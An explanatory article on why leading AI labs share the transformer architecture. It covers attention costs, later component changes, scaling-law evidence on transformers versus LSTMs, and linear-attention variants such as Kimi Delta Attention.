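# Why leading AI labs all build on the transformer, and how their research differs

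## What the leading labs have in common

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The strongest models of 2026 come from a few competing companies, called frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. As far as outsiders can tell, they all build on the transformer, a design that Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues published in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*.

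These companies differ in many other respects. Google trains its Gemini models on processors of its own design, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at a site in Texas on what it says were more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic built its business on corporate customers and filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, while the rocket company SpaceX owns xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Meta gave its language models away for years. Any of these companies would profit from a better design that its rivals lacked, so their shared use of the transformer needs an explanation. That explanation depends on how much their designs have in common, and the word "transformer" leaves more design choices open than it seems to.

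### One token through a transformer layer

To continue the sentence "The bridge closed after engineers found cracks in its" well, a language model has to connect "its" with "bridge", seven words earlier. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) lists 80 layers and a width *d* of 8,192 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a typical large model of 2023. Each layer consists of two blocks.

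In the first block, attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors, the query, the key and the value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a folder and the value like the folder's contents. The layer takes the dot product of the query of "its" with the key of each token up to that point, and a large result marks a good match. A function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for "its" is the average of all the values under these weights, so if "bridge" has a high weight, much of its value flows into the vector of "its". For all tokens at once, the formula is

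Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values and dₖ is the length of a key. The division by √dₖ has a statistical reason. The dot product of two random vectors with dₖ entries of typical size 1 has a typical size of √dₖ, and with inputs that large the softmax would put almost all the weight on a single token. A mask also sets the weights of later tokens to zero, because a model that is writing has no later tokens to consult.

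The layer runs this operation many times in parallel, in separate heads. Llama 2 70B has 64 heads of 128 dimensions each, and a fourth matrix combines their outputs into one vector. The layer then adds that vector to its input. Because of this addition, called the residual connection, a block only has to compute a correction to the vector, and the training signal has a direct path back through all 80 layers.

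The second block, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector, usually to 4*d* numbers. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each number, and a second matrix shrinks the vector back to *d* numbers. Another residual addition follows. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector of "its" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine how likely the model is to write each token next.

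### What attention costs

A rough count of arithmetic operations shows when attention requires a lot of computation. For a token at position *n*, the layer compares one query with *n* keys. Across all heads, this takes *nd* multiplications and about as many additions, or 2*nd* operations. Averaging the values takes another 2*nd*, for a total of 4*nd*. The rest of the layer consists of multiplications by fixed matrices. The four attention matrices hold 4*d*² parameters and the feed-forward network holds 8*d*². Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so the fixed matrices take 24*d*² operations.

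Attention and the rest of the layer require equal computation when 4*nd* = 24*d*², that is, at position *n* = 6*d*. For a width of 8,192, this is position 49,152. At position 2,000, attention adds only 4% to the computation in the rest of the layer, so a more efficient substitute would save almost nothing. At position one million, attention takes about 20 times as much computation as everything else in the layer. Over a whole document, the average position is half the length, so the totals are equal at a length of 12*d*, or about 98,000 tokens. Beyond that length, a document twice as long takes close to four times as much computation.

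Memory becomes a problem sooner. When the model writes a new token, each layer needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. To avoid recomputing them every time, the model stores them in the KV cache. Suppose a model has 80 layers, stores 8 sets of keys and values per layer with 128 dimensions each, and uses 2 bytes per number. One token then takes up 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, where one factor of 2 is for keys and values and the other is for the bytes. A million tokens take up 328 GB. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* gives roughly 320 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model at that length and adds that most hardware cannot hold it. Each user with a separate conversation needs a separate cache, and the processor has to read that entire cache for every token it writes.

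### The parts that changed after 2017

Developers have replaced almost every component of the 2017 transformer layer but kept its overall structure. *The Modern Transformer Block*, a lecture page from Oakland University, shows this by comparing the layers of 2017 and 2026 side by side. Meta's first Llama model already had most of the new components in 2023. The paper on it, *LLaMA*, lists three and names the model that inspired each, citing OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's PaLM and the open-source GPTNeo. So by early 2023 Meta was assembling its design largely from its competitors' published work.

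The change borrowed from GPT-3 concerns normalisation, a step that rescales a token's vector to a standard size. Without it, small changes in size compound from layer to layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the resulting difference between the first and last layers of a 128-layer transformer at a factor of 10³⁰, which requires growth of only about 72% per layer. The 2017 design normalised the vector after each residual addition. Most developers now normalise the input of each block instead and leave the residual path alone. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that this lets the training signal travel along that path undisturbed. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), normalising first somewhat lowers a model's performance, but most developers accept this because training is less likely to fail. The developers of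 GLM, a Chinese model family, still ran into instability with this arrangement above 100 billion parameters.

The normalisation formula also became simpler. The original version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Its successor, RMSNorm, only divides by the root mean square of the entries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes it as slightly faster at the same quality.

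Rotary positions replaced the transformer's original method of encoding where each token is. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the 2017 transformer added a position-dependent vector to each token at the start. The rotary method instead treats each query and key as a series of number pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the dot product of two rotated pairs only through the difference between their angles, which depends on the distance between the two tokens. The network no longer has to learn from examples that "three words back" means the same thing on page 1 and on page 50.

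In the feed-forward network, SwiGLU replaced the original nonlinear function, ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. SwiGLU computes two expanded versions of the vector, passes one through a smooth function and multiplies the two entry by entry, so that one version controls how much of the other gets through. This needs a third matrix, so developers cut the expanded width from 4*d* to 8*d*/3, which keeps the total at 8*d*² parameters and leaves the estimate above unchanged. The LLaMA team said it used SwiGLU for its better performance, which was found by experiment rather than derived from theory.

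Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. With 64 query heads and 8 sets, the cache is an eighth of the size. The example above already includes this saving; with 64 sets, a million tokens would need 2.6 TB. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka cites tests in which sharing performs about as well as giving each query head its own set. Tests by the Chinese company DeepSeek were less favourable to sharing, and the company compresses the keys and values instead.

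Mixture of experts is the largest of these changes. It divides the feed-forward network into many networks, called experts, and adds a small router that scores the experts for each token and activates only the highest-scoring few. In each such layer, DeepSeek V3 uses eight of 256 experts, chosen by the router, plus one that is always on, so 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, are active for any one token. More total parameters let a model store more knowledge, while the computation per token depends only on the active ones. All the experts have to sit in memory, however, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) also points to irregular memory access and the difficulty of spreading tokens evenly so that no single expert becomes a bottleneck.

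### How uniform the published designs are

The table compares five designs, starting with the original.

| Model | Normalisation | Feed-forward network | Keys and values | Reach of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | After each block | Single, ReLU | Separate for each head | All layers full |
| LLaMA (2023) | Before each block | Single, SwiGLU | Separate for each head | All layers full |
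| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | Before each block | 256 experts plus 1 shared, 9 active | Compressed | All layers full |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | Before and after | Single, gated | Shared in groups | 1 layer in 6 full |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Before each block | 128 experts, 4 active | Shared in groups | 1 layer in 2 full |

*The Crystallization of Transformer Architectures (2017–2025)*, a blog article, covers a wider set of 53 language models and shows an abrupt shift to rotary positions. Three of the 15 models before LLaMA use them, and all 38 from LLaMA onward do, at least in some layers. The table in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) lists the same combination of SwiGLU, grouped-query attention and rotary positions for Meta's Llama 3 and for Ministral 3, which the French company Mistral released two years later.

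The survey records what developers chose but does not test the choices against each other. It credits the standard parts with stable training and good quality for the computation used, and also with practical advantages, such as fast ready-made code for common chips and a smaller cache. Either set of reasons could lead developers to the same parts, so counting who uses them cannot show which set matters more. Controlled tests are more informative here. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) updates a 2021 comparison of proposed changes, and its headline result is that most of them still fail to carry over to models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. That would make the handful of changes that everyone adopted look like the few that worked out of many tried, though the models tested were far smaller than frontier models.

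Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* is the largest collection of designs, with 102 models on 5 September 2026. It ranges from GPT-2, released in 2019, to recent Chinese models with more than a trillion parameters. Not every entry is a transformer. xLSTM, for example, is a recurrent network, which carries a running memory from token to token and has no attention. The gallery does not include GPT-6, Claude or Gemini. The evidence for convergence comes mostly from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and inspect, and it does not cover the strongest closed models.

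The last column of the table raises the question of what counts as a transformer. In the narrow sense, a transformer uses full attention in every layer, meaning each token can draw on all earlier ones. In the broad sense, it is any stack of the kind of layers described above in which at least some use attention. LLaMA and DeepSeek V3 meet both definitions. OpenAI's gpt-oss models meet only the broad one, because every second layer limits each token to a window of 128 tokens. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) traces this alternation to GPT-3, a well-known transformer from 2020, which therefore doesn't meet the narrow definition either.

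Google has gone further in this direction. In Gemma 2, one of its open-weight models, half the layers had a window of 4,096 tokens. In Gemma 3, five in six layers have a window, and Google cut its size to 1,024 tokens. In Google's own tests, which Raschka reproduces, this had little effect on quality. Raschka reports in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* that the newer Gemma 4 26B keeps the ratio, with 25 window layers and 5 full ones. A window layer only has to store the tokens in its window, so if five in six layers of the 80-layer example had windows of 1,024 tokens, the cache for a million tokens would shrink from 328 GB to about 55 GB.

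The broad definition also includes hybrids, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory in most but not all layers. Some Chinese labs have released such models. Not all the leading labs use the transformer in the narrow sense, but as far as anyone can check, they all do in the broad sense.

### What the labs disclose about their own models

Meta has been the most open of the four companies, at least about its Llama models. The LLaMA paper lists the design choices, and outsiders could inspect the later versions directly. Raschka describes Llama 4, from April 2025, as very similar to DeepSeek V3, but with fewer, larger experts and with grouped rather than compressed keys and values. Meta's newer closed models, sold as Muse, have no such public description, so the Llama papers are only indirect evidence about them.

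Google says that Gemini is a transformer but discloses little else about its architecture. The Gemini 3 Pro card, from November 2025, describes the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer that takes in text, images and audio. It attributes part of the improvement over earlier models to changes in the architecture, but doesn't name the changes or give the number of layers, experts or parameters. Later cards add nothing about the architecture, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers the reader back to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Google also answered "We do not disclose this" when asked for the size of its training dataset, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

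However, Google is evidently willing to publish even unusual design ideas for its small, open-weight Gemma models. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents models from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, some with a single feed-forward network per layer and some with a mixture of experts. The 12-billion-parameter version drops the separate networks that usually preprocess images and audio, and feeds raw image patches and audio straight into the transformer.

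OpenAI follows a similar division. The data and training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, but it does not name an architecture. European law requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its training data, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives broad ranges of more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The required form does not cover the model's design. For gpt-oss, by contrast, OpenAI published the weights, the number of experts, the number of heads and the window size.

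We can therefore only infer that GPT-6 Astra is a transformer, though the inference is safe. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025 are transformers in the broad sense. Astra's layer count, size and mix of attention types are guesswork. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode (2026)*, a study of data-centre networks, works around this gap by enlarging gpt-oss-120b to create a realistic giant model for its calculations. The enlarged model has 5 trillion parameters, with 96 layers and 256 experts per layer, and keeps OpenAI's other design choices.

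Their stand-in can't establish anything certain about OpenAI's products, but it does show how much time those choices save at that scale. Lengthening the input from 32,000 to 5 million tokens adds 0.39 milliseconds of attention time to each step of writing. It would add 0.77 milliseconds if all layers had full attention, or 3.1 milliseconds if the only change were using 128 sets of keys and values per layer instead of 16.

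Anthropic discloses the least. Guruprakash and Krithika, who used only technical reports and reliable press, found that it has published research on training methods and the inner workings of models, but no architectural details of the models it sells. Their table still lists Claude as a GPT-type transformer. That is probably right, and hardly anyone in the field doubts it, but the classification is based on general belief rather than a statement about any particular Claude model.

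### The common recipe

The labs also train their models in much the same order. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and often in other media. The lab then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for success at tasks, increasingly ones with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists data for each of these stages, including theorem-proving problems for the last. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to research in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, the effort to make a model act as people intend. The common recipe is thus a transformer trained in these stages. Its outline is well known, but the labs keep the proportions,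 data and reward methods secret, and two labs that follow it can produce quite different models.

Labs can plan the expensive first stage in advance because of scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict how well a model will do from its size and its data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used this form in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers train a series of small models, fit the constants A, B, E, α and β to the results, and calculate what a far larger model should achieve. E is the part of the error that no increase in scale removes. The other two terms shrink slowly. With the value of α that Hoffmann and colleagues found, about 0.34, halving the second term takes nearly eight times as many parameters. Scaling up along this curve is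 expensive, but the gains are predictable, and the industry has followed it from the 340 million parameters of Google's BERT-Large in 2018 to models with more than a trillion. However, the constants apply only to the architecture and data on which the researchers fitted them. To predict how a different architecture would perform at full size, a lab has to pay for a new series of training runs, and small models may not reveal a weakness that appears only in large ones.

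## How the transformer replaced recurrent networks

Before the transformer, the standard design for language was the recurrent neural network, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory from each token to the next. Google's 2016 translation system, GNMT, was a recurrent network. By early 2021, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) described the transformer as the default choice for sequential data. Researchers have compared the two designs in some detail, so this first convergence is easier to explain than the later ones.

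### How an LSTM works

The most successful recurrent network was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. At step *t* it takes in the vector of the current token and its own previous output, hₜ₋₁, and updates a memory cₜ, which is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and gₜ is the new content. The vectors fₜ, iₜ and oₜ are gates, with entries between 0 and 1. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of each memory entry is kept, the input gate iₜ sets how much new content is added, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the memory appears in the output hₜ. The network predicts the next token from hₜ. It computes the new content and all three gates from the current token and the previous output, hₜ₋₁.

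In "The bridge closed after engineers found cracks in its", a recurrent network has to carry information about "bridge" through seven updates to use it at "its". Attention lets a model access the information at "bridge" directly when it processes "its".

The gates slow the fading of the error signal during training. A recurrent network learns by passing this signal backwards through its steps, and each step multiplies it by some factor. With a factor of 0.9, about 0.003% of the signal is left after 100 steps, while a forget gate at 0.99 preserves about 37%. Gates reduce the problem but don't remove it, according to *The End of Transformers?*, a survey of rival designs by Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025). The survey lists two further weaknesses of recurrent networks: the memory stays the same size however long the text is, and little of the training can run in parallel.

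### Why LSTM training leaves chips idle

In a recurrent network, each output hₜ depends on the previous output, hₜ₋₁, so a chip must process the tokens in order. A text of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 consecutive steps, each a small job of multiplying a few vectors by the layer's matrices. A graphics processor has thousands of arithmetic units and is efficient only when it has a lot of independent work to do at once, so most of its units sit idle when it processes a single text.

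Developers compensated by training on many texts in parallel. However, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, pointed out that memory limits how many long texts fit on a chip.

A transformer layer's output at one token doesn't depend on its output at any other token. Since the whole training text is available from the start, the layer can compute the queries, keys and values for a 1,000-token text in a few large matrix multiplications. A mask prevents earlier tokens from using information from later ones. The layers still run one after another, but their number doesn't grow with the text's length. "Attention Is All You Need" puts the number of sequential operations for n tokens at O(n) in a recurrent layer and O(1) in an attention layer. The path that a signal travels between two distant tokens also shrinks from O(n) to O(1).

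Attention also took less arithmetic than recurrence on the texts that models typically processed at the time. For a text of n tokens, each represented by a vector of d entries, an attention layer needs on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd², so attention needs fewer when n is smaller than d. That was usually true of single sentences, since even the smaller 2017 transformer used vectors of 512 entries.

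The transformer's advantage of processing tokens in parallel applies to training and to reading a prompt. When generating text, a transformer produces one token at a time, as an LSTM does, and its cache grows with each token while an LSTM's memory stays the same size.

### The translation results of 2017

Some recurrent translation systems already used attention before the transformer was introduced in 2017. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reports that adding a form of attention to a recurrent translator raised its English–German BLEU score by 2.8 points, to 16.8. BLEU measures how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of human translators, on a scale of 0 to 100. Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer to use attention without recurrence. The table compares their results with those of two earlier systems.

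| System | Type | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Training operations, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | Recurrent (LSTM) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S | Convolutional | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, base | Attention | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | Attention | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base transformer beat GNMT by 2.7 points on German with a seventh of the computation, but scored 1.8 points lower on French. The big transformer beat GNMT on both languages, and on French it used about a sixth of GNMT's computation. It trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

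ConvS2S combines neighbouring tokens through fixed-width filters and has no recurrence, so it also trains in parallel. The big transformer still beat it on both language pairs, so parallel training can't be the whole reason for the transformer's success.

Vaswani and colleagues estimated the operation counts by multiplying training time by the number of chips and a typical speed per chip. Eight chips at 9.5 trillion operations per second for three and a half days give the 2.3 × 10¹⁹ in the last row. This method counts a chip that is idle half the time the same as a busy one, so the comparison reflects both how much arithmetic a design needs and how well it keeps the hardware occupied.

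A year later, *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reported a big transformer that reached 29.3 BLEU on English–German after 85 minutes of training on 16 machines. This shows how fast transformer training had become, but it doesn't measure the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, because part of the speed-up came from newer chips and LSTM developers could also spread their batches over several machines. By then the transformer had nearly won out over recurrent networks in translation. The industry's *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) still included GNMT, but only to represent recurrent networks in general, and acknowledged that GNMT was less accurate than the transformer.

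### Where in a text the LSTM falls behind

Translation systems of that period mostly handled one sentence at a time. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) compared LSTMs and transformers on general web text. They trained both on the same data with the same context of 1,024 tokens, and plotted the loss against the number of parameters.

The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a text as well as the transformers did, but their predictions stopped improving within about 100 tokens, while the transformers' predictions kept improving through the whole context. The average gap widened as the models grew. Kaplan and colleagues plot the gap as curves and don't give a single number for it.

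Unlike the translation results, this comparison separates the LSTM's use of context from its training speed. It holds the number of parameters equal and ignores training time, so idle chips can't explain the LSTM's deficit. The LSTM does worse because it makes less use of earlier text, which is consistent with its fixed-size memory. The gap grows with scale because larger transformers gain more from the context that LSTMs could not use. In the transformers, loss fell as a power of a token's position, and it fell more steeply in larger models.

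Replacing the LSTM with a transformer had a large effect, but changing the transformer's layout hardly mattered. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

### Attempts to improve on the transformer

Researchers soon proposed dozens of changes to the transformer, usually with experiments in which the new version performed better. Narang and colleagues at Google rebuilt more than 40 of them in one codebase. They compared each with a plain transformer of 223 million parameters, kept the training settings fixed, and held either the parameter count or the computation roughly equal where they could. They measured loss and performance on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement.

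Some of the exceptions were small changes, such as a different nonlinear function. Others made the model larger or slower. Several came from the codebase used for the comparison, which suggests that a gain can depend on details of the software. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code for mistakes in how it implemented them. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the code was correct.

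The changes that helped include parts that are now standard. SwiGLU lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789, RMSNorm to 1.821, and a mixture of experts to 1.785 with little extra computation. SwiGLU and RMSNorm had passed a controlled test two years before Meta used them in LLaMA, which is some evidence that the labs share these parts because they work, and not just because they copy each other.

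The fixed settings came from earlier work on transformers, so they may have favoured the plain version. Narang and colleagues answer that a useful change should not need special tuning. They did try tuning one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. After 25 attempts, its loss early in training fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the plain transformer's 2.182. But they tested more than 40 designs, and a lab that had spent years working on one of the others might have found better settings for it.

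In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures at different sizes, training over 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The plain transformer improved fastest with scale, although it was not the best at every size. The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, shows that results from small models can mislead. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, its smallest version scored 57.1 against the plain transformer's 56.9, and the next size up led 66.2 to 65.3. But it trailed 70.5 to 74.0 at around 220 million parameters, and 78.3 to 81.5 at two to three billion.

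The Performer, an early form of linear attention, did much worse. Going from the base to the large size improved its pretraining score by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the plain transformer. But it was already far behind at the smallest size, so this result is weak evidence about later forms of linear attention. Tay and colleagues did not test an LSTM.

The 2026 update to Narang's study, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, tests 19 newer changes against a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters. Two changes reliably beat the baseline after a correction for the number of tests. One is Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to zero and raises the average score on 12 benchmarks from 48.3% to 49.2%. The other, HybridNorm, moves some of the normalisation steps, but its training broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. All versions again shared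 one set of training settings, and better settings might have prevented these failures.

### Why gains disappear in larger models

Some reported gains were not real. In the 2026 study, three baseline models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data scored between 48.2% and 48.5%. If a researcher trains only one model of each kind, a difference of 0.3 percentage points can be luck, and lucky results are more likely to be published.

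Other gains are real but depend on scale. For models trained with a well-chosen balance of parameters and data, a simplified scaling law relates the loss L to the amount of training computation C:

L = E + A / Cᵅ

E is again the error that remains at any scale. A change to the design can lower A, which reduces the removable loss by the same percentage at every scale, or raise the exponent α, which makes that loss fall faster as scale increases. Researchers can't distinguish these effects with a small experiment at a single size. Suppose a new design has a removable loss 5% lower than the transformer's in a small test, but an exponent of 0.088 instead of 0.093. Its lead disappears after computation increases roughly 30,000-fold, and beyond that it is worse. One plausible reason is that a built-in assumption about language helps a small model that has seen little text, but restricts a large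 one that could have learned something better from its data.

Large models also fail in ways that small ones do not. More layers give small instabilities more chances to grow, which is consistent with HybridNorm's breakdown. Loss can also be a poor guide to benchmark performance. Sigmoid attention, another change in the 2026 study, replaces the softmax with a function that scores each token independently. With this change, the model's loss was only 2.4% above the baseline, but its benchmark average was 16 percentage points lower.

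### How much of the progress came from this one change

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and fitted the same formula to each family. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. They also built a "retro" transformer without the later changes to normalisation, position encoding, the nonlinear function and the learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, so those changes had almost no effect on how the model scales.

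Given these exponents, a transformer needs computation proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72, to match an LSTM trained with computation C. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in C. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the factor at about 77 for the computing budgets of 2017 and, by extrapolation, 352 for those of 2023.

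They set this against an influential estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by which better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their own reconstruction reaches 3,360, the product of three factors:

- 352 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers
- 3.7 for a better balance between parameters and data, following the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues
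- about 2.6 for all the other changes they included.

The switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. At the smallest scale tested, all the changes combined, including the switch, give a factor of only 7.9. A company with a large computing budget has therefore gained far more from the transformer than a university group has.

Other methods give quite different shares. *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a formula to 230 published models and compared the predicted loss of transformers and other networks at the same size and amount of data. It estimated a factor of about 7, or 20% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues cite a factor of 60 from the same work.

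The figure of 352 is also uncertain because it extends the fitted curves more than ten thousand times beyond the experiments. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total of 3,360 could be anything from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at a point inside the tested range. The LSTMs had a single layer, though two-layer versions did worse. Their error signal ran back only 32 tokens, which may have made it harder for them to learn connections between distant tokens. Transformers have had years of tuning, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap.

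Two other features of the experiment, however, favored the LSTM. The texts were only 128 tokens long, so the transformer could gain little from distant context, where Kaplan and colleagues had found its advantage. The study also counts arithmetic operations, not hours, so it leaves out the time that chips sit idle while training an LSTM. Nobody has published a comparison with a well-tuned LSTM at the scale of a frontier model, understandably, given how much computing it would take. These findings also apply only to the classic LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned version, which can train in parallel, improves steadily with scale.

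The best recent evidence on the years after the switch is Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026. It describes training runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations that combine published model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better model recipes over those six years, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, made training 3.7 times as efficient, while better data made it 12 times as efficient. This agrees with the small effect of later changes in Gundlach's experiments. But the article warns against concluding that work on models was unimportant, because much of it made very large training runs possible by preventing breakdowns and saving memory, a benefit that small runs can't measure.

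Because the better design can depend on scale, a successor to the transformer is also hard to recognise. If the curves of Gundlach and colleagues held for very small models, they would cross near 10¹³ operations, about a thousandth of the smallest amount used in the fits. Below that point the LSTM would be the better design, and a researcher who tested only there would have rejected the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that other designs today also do worse in small experiments but better in large ones. To find one, a lab would have to pay for large runs of a design that had done worse in every small experiment.

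## MiniMax and Moonshot: whether to keep full attention

Linear attention keeps the fixed-size memory of the LSTM but can train in parallel. The fixed size limits how much the memory can hold, but it also means that processing the millionth token takes no more work than processing the tenth. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, built large models with linear attention and published the weights. MiniMax adopted it in January 2025 and went back to full attention that October. In the same month, Moonshot released a test model with linear attention in three quarters of its layers. It used the same layout in July 2026 for Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model.

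### How linear attention works

Linear attention leaves out the softmax of full attention and uses the dot product of query and key directly as a weight, so the output for a query q is the sum of (q·kᵢ)vᵢ over all earlier tokens i. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the technical newsletter codepointer, works through the algebra. The term (q·kᵢ)vᵢ equals qᵀ(kᵢvᵢᵀ), where kᵢvᵢᵀ is a matrix holding every product of a key entry and a value entry. Because this matrix doesn't depend on the query, the layer can add it to a running total S when the token arrives, then discard the key and value. Full attention can't do this, because the exponential in the softmax ties every weight to a particular query.

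S is the layer's whole memory of the text. In Kimi K3, keys and values have 128 entries, so each head's memory is a matrix of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, whether the layer has read ten tokens or a million. In *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (2026), Chen, Choudhari and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis count about 7 × 128² operations per head to update and read K3's version of this memory for each token. A layer with 64 heads, like those of Llama 2 70B, would therefore need 7.3 million operations per token. Full attention in the same layer reaches that figure at position 224 and needs 33 billion operations at position one million.

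A toy example shows how a fixed-size memory can mix up its entries. Suppose a text gives three ages: Anna is 5, Ben is 3 and Carl is 10. Let each key have two entries and each value be a single number, so that the memory is a pair of numbers. Anna's key is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1). After these two ages are stored, the memory is 5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (5, 3), and a query with Anna's key returns exactly 5. Only two keys can be perpendicular in two dimensions, so Carl's key has to overlap with the others. Let it be (0.6, 0.8). Adding 10 × (0.6, 0.8) changes the memory to (11, 11), which returns 11 for Anna, 11 for Ben and 15.4 for Carl. Full attention stores the three key-value pairs separately, and if the layer multiplies the query by 20 before the softmax, it returns 5.002 for Anna.

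The delta rule, used in a layer called DeltaNet, reduces these errors. Before writing, the layer looks up what the memory already returns for the new key, and it writes only the difference between that and the new value. For Carl's key, the memory (5, 3) returns 5.4, which is 4.6 too low, so the layer adds 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and the memory becomes (7.76, 6.68). Carl's age is now correct. Anna's comes out as 7.76 and Ben's as 6.68, which are closer to their real ages than 11 but still wrong. With keys of 128 entries, some overlap is unavoidable after 128 tokens.

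Old entries also take up room after they stop mattering. Gated DeltaNet therefore adds the LSTM's forget gate, which multiplies the whole memory by a factor α between 0 and 1 before each update. A factor of 0.5 would turn (5, 3) into (2.5, 1.5), weakening the entries for Anna and Ben equally. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), Moonshot's refinement, gives each row of the matrix its own factor. Factors of 1 and 0.1 would turn (5, 3) into (5, 0.3), keeping Anna's entry and nearly erasing Ben's. The model recomputes the factors at each token.

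The table lists the update rules. S′ is the memory after any fading, and β is a number that controls how strongly the layer writes.

| Layer | Memory after fading, S′ | What the layer adds to S′ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Sₜ₋₁ | kₜvₜᵀ |
| Mamba-2 | αₜSₜ₋₁ | kₜvₜᵀ |
| DeltaNet | Sₜ₋₁ | βₜkₜ(vₜ − S′ᵀkₜ)ᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | αₜSₜ₋₁ | βₜkₜ(vₜ − S′ᵀkₜ)ᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Diag(αₜ)Sₜ₋₁ | βₜkₜ(vₜ − S′ᵀkₜ)ᵀ |

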